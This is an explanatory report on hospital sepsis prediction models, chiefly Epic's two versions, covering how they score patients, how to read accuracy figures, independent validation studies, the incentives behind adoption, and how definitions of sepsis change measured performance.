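# Lessons from Deployed Sepsis Prediction Models for Governing AI in Clinical Care

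## What is a sepsis prediction model, and why did hospitals adopt them?

A sepsis prediction model is a program that uses a hospital patient's data to score how likely the patient is to have or soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the score is high enough, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. In the United States, most of these programs run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a hospital's patient data. The most widely used ones come from Epic Systems, which also sells the EHR they run in. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's first model after its release in 2018. Researchers outside the company later found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Sepsis alerts are therefore an unusually well-documented case of AI entering patient care before there was enough evidence that it worked, and they are relevant to how hospitals and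 regulators should oversee newer clinical AI.

### The disease and the case for speed

Sepsis starts with an infection, most often in the lungs, urinary tract, skin or gut. In some people, the body's response to the infection sets off a chain reaction that damages tissue and can stop organs from working. According to *About Sepsis*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in the hospital or are discharged to hospice care. One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during that stay, though sepsis did not necessarily cause the death, since many were already very ill. Most cases begin before the patient reaches the hospital, so emergency departments do much of the work of spotting sepsis.

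Doctors try to treat sepsis early, with antibiotics and with fluids and drugs that keep blood flowing to the organs. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites the commonly repeated figure that each hour of delay can cut survival by 8%. *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* reports that when hospitals finished the initial set of tests and treatments sooner, this was associated with fewer deaths, after adjustment for how sick patients were.

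The evidence for treating sepsis quickly is weaker than the urgency suggests, though. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the main international guidance, recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour when a patient probably has sepsis or is in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure from sepsis). For patients who might have sepsis but are not in shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. It rates the certainty of evidence for each of these time limits as very low. Untreated sepsis kills, but it is much less settled how much a patient gains from being treated an hour or two earlier, which is often all the extra time an alert can provide.

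Sepsis is hard to recognize early because its first signs, such as fever, a fast heartbeat, confusion and shortness of breath, also accompany many other conditions. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not". This is partly because sepsis is a grouping rather than one disease. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* that the label covers different organisms, sites of infection and failing organs, and that no single marker consistently predicts it. Treating everyone who looks unwell carries its own risks. Antibiotics have side effects, some of them severe, and promote resistant bacteria, while too much intravenous fluid is also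 harmful.

### From checklists to learned models

Hospitals screened for sepsis with simple rules long before they used machine learning. The best known, SIRS (Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome), has four criteria: a temperature that is too high or too low, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing, and an abnormal white blood cell count. A patient who meets at least two of them screens positive. A later rule, qSOFA (quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), requires at least two of three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and an altered mental state.

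The rules err in opposite directions. Schertz and colleagues cite pooled figures in which SIRS catches 88% of sepsis cases but also flags 74% of patients without sepsis. In the same figures, qSOFA flags only 28% of patients without sepsis but misses 39% of cases. In their own data, from 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals, both rules caught a larger share of cases than in the pooled figures, but SIRS still flagged 58% of the admissions without sepsis. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians noted that women in labor can meet the SIRS criteria. They said Epic built a replacement because the criteria were so broad, and that it identified more patients correctly and set off fewer alerts.

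Simple scores are still in use. The 2026 guideline panel recommends SIRS, or one of several early warning scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs, over qSOFA as a single screening tool.

A learned model replaces the fixed cut-offs with weights that a computer derives from past patients. Developers collect old records, mark each one as sepsis or not according to some rule (the outcome label, on which experts disagree), and fit a formula that separates the two groups. In logistic regression, the simplest common method, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

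risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the patient's values, such as heart rate or age, and the b's are the weights. A *penalized* version shrinks the weights towards zero so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the old data. With gradient-boosted trees, the computer instead builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. This lets the model pick up combinations, such as a heart rate that matters more when blood pressure is falling.

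### From a blood test to an alert

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough. A nurse records his temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure in the EHR, which already holds his age and past diagnoses. An hour later the laboratory returns his blood count. Epic's software recalculates his score every 15 minutes from the data then in his record, so the score might be 12 before the blood count arrives and 31 after. If the hospital has set its alert threshold at 25, the second score triggers a notification.

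The second version of Epic's model uses 66 inputs, which the developers selected from 900 candidates, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Its score runs from 0 to 100 but is not the patient's percentage chance of having sepsis. Epic recommended 25 as a threshold for initial evaluation, and each health system then chooses its own. Choosing locally makes sense because the score needed to catch 60% of cases can vary between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that it was 14 at one and 37 at another.

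The score also depends on what staff have already done. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, because they vary too much. Someone therefore has to order the test before the model becomes useful. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection.

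Hospitals differ in who gets the alert and what they must do about it. *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis* describes a rule-based system in one emergency department that put the alert on the nurses' work list. The nurse then paged a doctor, and the software muted further alerts on that patient for at least a day. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose its rapid response nurses, who already handled deteriorating patients, to receive the alerts because an earlier tool had left frontline staff tired of them. At the hospitals that Schertz and colleagues studied, staff did not have to act on a positive screen. In all these arrangements, the software helps a patient only if someone sees the alert, believes it and acts sooner than they otherwise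 would have.

### The main systems

Epic's two sepsis models are the most widely used, measured by number of hospitals. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v1, from 2018) is a penalized logistic regression that Epic developed on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations. The second (ESM v2, from 2022) uses gradient-boosted trees, and a hospital can retune it on data from its own past patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used v2 and more than 100 organizations still used v1.

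The other systems that come up most often began at universities or at smaller companies:

- TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, comes from Johns Hopkins University. The company Bayesian Health sells it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it.
- Sepsis Watch is a deep-learning model, meaning a large neural network, that Duke built on its own patients after its team found no validated machine-learning model for adults arriving in the emergency department.
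- COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, is also a deep-learning model. It marks a case as indeterminate when the patient's data look too unlike the data used to train it.
- Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis, combines EHR data with blood markers of infection and inflammation, and sorts patients into risk groups.

### How to read the accuracy figures

People often disagree about these models because they are quoting different measures, so it helps to work through the measures with made-up numbers. In this example, 10 of 100 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 24 of the 100.

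| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | flagged with sepsis ÷ all with sepsis | 6/10 = 60% |
| Specificity | unflagged without sepsis ÷ all without sepsis | 72/90 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged with sepsis ÷ all flagged | 6/24 = 25% |
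| Negative predictive value | unflagged without sepsis ÷ all unflagged | 72/76 = 95% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 1 ÷ PPV | 4 |

Staff mostly notice the result in the last row, which is that they check four flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the four missed cases but also flag more patients who don't have sepsis.

PPV falls when sepsis is less common, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table uses a sepsis rate of 10%, but only about 3% of the hospital visits that Wong and colleagues studied involved sepsis. At 3%, PPV drops from 25% to about 8%, and staff would check about 12 patients for each case of sepsis. The negative predictive value is high for almost any model when few patients have sepsis.

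Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. The 100 patients above form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 720 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that the AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas measures such as PPV describe performance at one of them. A hospital runs its alert at one threshold, so a model with a respectable AUROC can still produce alerts that are wrong most of the time.

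A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often sepsis occurs. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have sepsis. Halving every risk estimate would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients' ranking would stay the same, but a well-calibrated model would then understate risk by half.

All of these numbers also depend on how evaluators treat lead time and what they count. Lead time is the gap between the alert and either the onset of sepsis or clinicians' recognition of it. An alert that comes no earlier than the doctor's own recognition is of little use, however accurate it is. An encounter-level evaluation counts one result per hospital visit, while a prediction-level evaluation counts every score the model produces, which can mean hundreds per patient.

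### Why hospitals switched them on

Pressure to act on sepsis came from several directions, including an early mandate from New York State. In 2013, after a New York family lost a relative to sepsis and campaigned for change, the state required all its hospitals to adopt protocols for treating it fast, as *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis* describes. The minimum was a three-hour "bundle": blood cultures before antibiotics, a test for lactate (a sign of poor blood flow) and broad-spectrum antibiotics. *Three Year, Statewide, Assessment of Impact of Time to Sepsis Bundle Completion* (Carreno, Nero and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the regulations as a mandate for methods of rapidly identifying and treating patients with sepsis, though the state left the details to each hospital.

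Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, followed in 2015 with SEP-1, a quality measure that tracks whether hospitals complete a similar bundle. The measure gives hospitals a direct reason to want alerts, because staff cannot complete the bundle on time if they have not noticed that a patient has sepsis.

For years, hospitals lost no money for poor compliance with SEP-1 as long as they reported their results in full, Brooks reported in the newsletter *ED Management*. CMS's *FY 2024 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2023) made SEP-1 count towards performance-based payment from fiscal year 2026. That program withholds 2% of a hospital's base payments and redistributes the money according to scores on many measures, including SEP-1. Hospitals need about 60% compliance to start earning achievement points and about 84% for the top score, according to the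 *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026) from MHA, a hospital association. Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), sepsis readmissions will also affect payment from fiscal year 2030. Because performance-based payment came later, it cannot explain why hospitals adopted Epic's model in the years after 2018. Reporting requirements and reputation probably explain more of that, though the payment rules now give hospitals a reason to keep some kind of alert running.

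People disagree about whether SEP-1 is a good target. Brooks reported that a coalition including the American College of Emergency Physicians and the Infectious Diseases Society of America wanted Medicare to replace it with measures of patient outcomes, partly out of concern about needless antibiotics. Supporters replied that hospitals change when money is at stake, and pointed to the fall in bloodstream infections from central lines after Medicare attached consequences to them. The trade publication Becker's cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which SEP-1 compliance was not associated with lower mortality after the researchers adjusted for patient complexity. If that finding holds up, a model could improve a hospital's SEP-1 score without reducing deaths.

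Professional guidelines added to the pressure from regulators. The 2026 guideline panel recommends that hospitals run a sepsis improvement program that includes screening of acutely ill, high-risk patients, and it rates the evidence for screening as moderate, well above its rating for antibiotic timing. The 2021 edition also strongly recommended screening. Hospital sepsis committees also needed something to implement. *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals* (2023) found that by 2022, 73% of the 5,221 hospitals in a federal survey had a committee that monitored sepsis care.

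Many hospitals could get a sepsis model from Epic, the company that already supplied their electronic health records (EHRs). The University of Michigan reported that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic when its researchers tested the company's first sepsis model. A hospital with Epic's EHR could turn the model on without hiring data scientists, as Duke's approach required, or connecting another company's product to its records. Epic also paid some hospitals for using its models. It supplied a tool for checking the sepsis model on local patients, but hospitals could choose whether to use it. New York's mandate, SEP-1 and the screening guidance all created demand for a way to find sepsis early, but none required a hospital to show first that its model worked on its own patients.

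## How accurate was the most widely used model when outsiders tested it?

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's first sepsis model (v1) in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's past scores with the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations, or about 7%.

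In outside testing, Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic's internal documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### The Michigan numbers

The Michigan team counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the CDC's surveillance criteria. They also counted patients whose record held a sepsis diagnosis code, as long as two SIRS criteria and a sign of organ failure appeared within six hours of one another. They used only scores from before the onset of sepsis, since a later alert doesn't predict anything. The hospital's alert threshold was 6, and at that threshold the counts work out like this:

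| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83%, a positive predictive value of 12% and a negative predictive value of 95%. A model that never flagged anyone would have a negative predictive value of 93%, only slightly lower. Staff who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would have needed to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that they would have needed 109 evaluations per case if they had reevaluated patients every time the score reached 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

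Doctors and nurses find most sepsis without software, so the Michigan team also estimated what the model would have added. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged, 660 received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, who made up 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Press coverage, following the researchers' own wording, often said the model found 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed. That percentage uses the wrong denominator, and the correct figure is somewhat more favorable to Epic. Of the 1,709 patients whom the model failed to flag, 60% still got timely antibiotics, so roughly 680 did not. Adding the 183 flagged patients who also did not get them in time makes about 870 whom the hospital treated late or not at all. The model flagged only about 21% of these, and staff would have had to check 38 flagged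 patients to find each of the 183.

### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team willing to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses better because it would produce fewer false positives.

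Michigan's threshold of 6 was near the bottom of the range that Epic suggested, which *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives as 5 to 8. A threshold of 8 would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at 6. The threshold also cannot explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC covers every threshold.

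Epic also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before turning the model on. With v1, there seems to have been little to tune except the threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes v1 as a regression with static coefficients, so its weights were the same at every hospital. Changing the threshold affects which patients trigger an alert, but not how the model ranks them. Epic's objection applies much better to v2, which hospitals can retrain on their own data.

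Epic then pointed to favorable results elsewhere, chiefly from Prisma Health in South Carolina, where it said the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The Prisma researchers later published an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. But as Dutta and colleagues point out, the Prisma researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, which also leaves their mortality result open to bias. Epic had also used billing codes to develop the model. The Prisma result is therefore decent evidence that v1 could identify patients whom another health system would later bill for sepsis, but weaker evidence that it could warn doctors of sepsis they didn't already suspect.

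Epic's best reply, based on Michigan's own count, was that the model would likely have identified in real time 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed. That could be a real benefit, since delayed treatment may have badly harmed some of them. But 183 is an upper limit on how many patients the alerts could have helped. To help them all, staff would have had to pick them out from nearly 6,800 other flagged patients, and each alert for them would have had to arrive early enough to change treatment.

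### How the timing of scores changes the result

None of these replies explains the difference between 0.63 and 0.76 or more. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. When Epic developed v1, it dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

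Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how much timing alone can change v1's measured accuracy. They used 77,582 hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, which overlap with those in the 2021 study. They calculated accuracy three times, each time using the highest score a patient had reached by a different cutoff point.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | PPV at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
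| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital looks very good or useless depending on which scores are counted. The 0.87 includes scores from after patients already had sepsis, so it is almost no use to a clinician for judging early warning. The 0.47 counts only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and it is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

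Part of the drop to 0.47 probably reflects how little anyone knows about a patient early on. To check this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out anything a doctor had ordered. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But v1's fell further, which fits the suspicion that its scores partly reflected decisions doctors had already made. The orders are an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, because doctors order antibiotics and blood tests for other reasons too. Even so, v1 seems unlikely to have given Michigan's doctors much early warning.

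### Later tests of the first model

Michigan's hospital is a large academic center with many very sick patients, so its results alone could not show how v1 performed elsewhere. A 2023 research letter by Lyons and colleagues covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

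The researchers attributed this to sepsis being harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A fast heartbeat and low blood pressure stand out in someone who came in with a cough, but much less in someone on chemotherapy with failing kidneys. They suggested that the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But those hospitals also have fewer sepsis cases to detect.

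*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested v1 in two county emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 visits from 2023 and the same threshold of 6. The model flagged 5% of visits, compared with 18% of hospitalizations at Michigan. Over the whole hospital stay, it caught 41% of sepsis cases, and 31% of flagged patients had sepsis, both better results than at Michigan.

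Among flagged patients who had sepsis, half of the alerts came after onset, and the median lead time was zero minutes. When the researchers credited the model only with sepsis that followed within six hours of an alert, sensitivity fell to 15% and PPV to 8%. This test is strict because it counts 1,703 flagged patients as false alarms even though they had sepsis at some other point in their stay. But an emergency physician who gets an alert needs to know whether to act now, and the stricter figures better reflect the model's accuracy for that purpose.

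Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random. It nearly matched v1 on specificity (about 95%) and negative predictive value (about 98%) because few emergency department patients have sepsis. Its sensitivity was far lower, at about 1%, so v1 was better than chance. The comparison mainly shows that the two high percentages mean little when a vendor or hospital quotes them alone. v1's alert was live throughout the study, which probably raised the model's measured accuracy, if anything. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis.

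Earlier outside tests of v1 found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to Tuttle and colleagues. Researchers at the New York health system Northwell Health pooled some of these results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Their average for v1 was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval lies below the range Epic had reported.

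The average of 0.65 for sepsis came from only three studies. The review included 22, but they covered all of Epic's prediction tools, including ones for readmissions and missed appointments. The three pooled studies covered 922,754 encounters, most of them from the nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues had studied. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between settings or methods rather than chance. A hospital considering v1 therefore could not have read 0.65 as a forecast for its own patients.

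In a statement published in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the pooled studies were mostly of its first-generation models. It added that outsiders had since validated its current sepsis model at four health systems, and that it already advises customers to validate and customize models locally. The studies were mostly of older models, as Epic said, but they still matter because more than 100 organizations were still running the old model in August 2025.

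### The second version

The test Epic cited, by Wong and colleagues, is much more favorable to the company. It covered 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits that ended in discharge, at four health systems: Michigan again, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory-affiliated hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital (one that takes patients regardless of their ability to pay). At all four, v2 triggered the live alerts while v1 kept scoring the same patients in the background. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers calculated the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

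| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis onset, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for want of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
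| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

This time, outside testing supported the vendor's figures. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for v2, and three of the four sites matched or beat the bottom of that range, with Michigan just below it. At these PPVs, staff would check between four and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the alerts would miss 40% of cases.

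MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the sites tested, at 0.92, compared with 0.85 at OHSU. But a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis at OHSU (26%, compared with 20% at MetroHealth), because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more of its sepsis patients with no sign that anything was wrong. Even a compromise threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, compared with more than 60% at the other three sites.

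v2 outperformed v1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Across the four systems, v1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%; v2 roughly doubled the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. But v1's AUROC at its best site (0.84) was higher than v2's at its worst (0.82), so performance depended about as much on the hospital as on the model version.

The new model also did better on the test that v1 had failed at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, v2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, v2 was ahead of the clinicians by a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

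Some of v2's advantage may come from local tuning. All four sites had tuned v2 on their own past patients before they switched it on, and nobody tested an untuned version. The study therefore compared a locally tuned model with a fixed one, and its results can't separate the effect of v2's better design from the effect of tuning. A hospital that used v2 without tuning it could not count on these results.

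The live alerts may also have biased the comparison in v2's favor. A v2 alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Because v1's scores were hidden, they could not have this effect. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and v1 had already been setting off alerts in the same workflow. That seems reasonable, and alert effects alone are unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

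Epic shouldn't get credit for the whole difference between Michigan's 0.63 in the 2021 study and MetroHealth's 0.92 in the 2026 study, because the two studies covered different patients. The 2021 study included only admitted patients. In the 2026 study, half of the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis.

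Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained v2 in silent mode at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in and around Boston, across 198,494 encounters in 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence the outcome it was predicting. Using the Sepsis-3 definition on which they had trained the model, they found an AUROC of 0.89 overall and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. PPV at 60% sensitivity was 20%, in line with both Epic's figures and the four-site study.

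### Patients the model could not score, and the fairness audit

In the four-site study, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because of Epic's advice about scores from that hour. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

The accuracy figures therefore describe only the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as misses, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory. This count is harsh because many of the excluded patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, and their doctors may have needed no help. But a hospital that hopes the software will catch most of its sepsis should expect results closer to these lower figures. The exclusion rate also depends on how quickly a hospital draws and processes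 blood, which changing the model cannot fix.

Wong and colleagues also audited v2 for fairness by comparing its scores and AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. Accuracy closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. Apart from that, they found no major sign that the model worked better or worse for any group.

The figures from Mass General Brigham look similar. The AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients, and White patients had the highest sepsis rate of the three groups.

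These results are reassuring up to a point, but both studies counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered cultures or antibiotics. If doctors missed sepsis more often in one group and never treated it, those patients would be counted as not having sepsis, and this kind of audit would not reveal the problem.

### Why accuracy travels to some hospitals and not others

The model's accuracy seems to depend most on the hospital's mix of patients. In the four-site study, v2 was less accurate at Michigan and OHSU, which take the most complex cases, than at Emory and MetroHealth, which include community and safety-net hospitals. Lyons and colleagues had found the same pattern for v1.

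The pattern also holds within a single health system, where Dutta and colleagues found that scores predicted sepsis in the following eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. Long stays probably add to the difficulty, since a patient who receives 93 scores has more chances to cross the threshold by accident than one who receives 11.

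In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, Duke University's model, on 205,005 past encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, which is higher than most results for v2 and varies much less. This shows that a model from one academic center can work well elsewhere.

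There are reasons not to conclude that Duke's model is simply better than Epic's, however. Community emergency departments are about the easiest setting there is for a sepsis model, the team included people who had worked on Sepsis Watch at Duke, and nobody ran the two models on the same patients. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.25. Dutta and colleagues' figure for v2 was 0.24, so despite the difference in AUROC, the two models may produce a similar proportion of false alarms. (The comparison is loose, because this measure rises and falls with the sepsis rate.)

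Local fitting is the other obvious possibility. Every good result for v2 comes from a hospital that trained or tuned it on its own records, and v1, which hospitals could not refit, gave the widest spread of results. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why v2 did as well at their hospitals as it had in Epic's own tests. This is plausible, but it remains a guess without a test of untuned v2.

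Local habits can also weaken a model even when its patients resemble those it was built on. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), researchers tested a commercial model for children in two emergency departments of a large pediatric health system. They judged it by the alerts nurses would see, given the local threshold and timing, and it performed worse than the vendor had reported. They attributed the gap to differences in workflow, documentation and patients. If nurses at one hospital record a child's mental state at triage and nurses at another record it an hour later, the same child could get different scores.

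Sepsis was also rare among these children, with 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits after the model went live, or about 0.3%. A model with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, as in the earlier worked example, would flag about 100 children for each one with sepsis. Even so, after the hospitals introduced the alert, they gave the first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics perhaps 10 minutes sooner. Care can therefore be faster after a hospital introduces a model, even if the model is less accurate than advertised.

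## How does the definition of sepsis shape what a model learns and how good it looks?

To train or test a sepsis model, someone first has to decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. No laboratory result settles either question. CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* explains that sepsis has no confirmatory test, so diagnosis rests on clinical judgment about whether the patient has an infection and whether organs are failing. In *Sepsis in silico*, Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues (2025) note that a bloodstream infection does not always lead to sepsis, and a patient can have sepsis with a negative blood culture.

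Developers therefore write a rule, the outcome label, that a computer can apply to hundreds of thousands of old records. The model learns to predict whatever the rule labels as sepsis. Several rules are in common use, and they often classify the same patient differently.

### The competing labels

Expert panels have revised the definition of sepsis twice since 1991. The original definition required an infection plus signs of inflammation (the SIRS criteria). A 2001 revision divided the condition into sepsis, severe sepsis (sepsis with organ dysfunction) and septic shock. Sepsis-3, from 2016, required organ dysfunction and dropped the "severe" category. Al-Sultani and colleagues report that Medicare still uses the 2001 scheme for its SEP-1 quality measure.

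| Label | Who counts as having sepsis | When sepsis begins |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit billing codes | The hospital billed for sepsis or septic shock | The codes carry no time |
| Implicit billing codes | The hospital billed for an infection and for organ dysfunction in the same stay | The codes carry no time |
| SIRS-based (severe sepsis) | Known or suspected infection, at least two SIRS criteria and new organ failure | When the patient meets the last criterion |
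| Sepsis-3 | A culture and antibiotics close together, plus a rise of at least 2 points in an organ failure score | Differs between studies |
| CDC Adult Sepsis Event | A blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics in a row (fewer if the patient dies first) and organ dysfunction | The earliest of those events |
| Physician review | Doctors read the record and decide | Doctors decide |

The Ohio Hospital Association's *Adult Sepsis Criteria* (2024) lists the SIRS thresholds hospitals use: a temperature above 38.3 °C or below 36.0 °C, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000. Signs of organ failure include a systolic blood pressure below 90 and a level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, above 2.0 mg/dL. These cut-offs vary by source. The Ohio criteria set the limit for mean arterial pressure at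 65, while *Impact of a Mental Health Diagnosis on Emergency Department Adherence*, a study of SEP-1 compliance, set it at 70.

Sepsis-3 measures organ failure with the SOFA score, which rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. It doesn't measure infection directly, so researchers infer infection from when clinicians took cultures and gave antibiotics. In the usual version, which *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* follows, antibiotics must start within 72 hours after a culture, or a culture must follow within 24 hours after antibiotics. Wong and colleagues, who ran the four-site test of Epic's second model, describe the two windows in reverse. This may only be a wording error, but if they coded it that way, they counted slightly different patients than studies that use the usual version.

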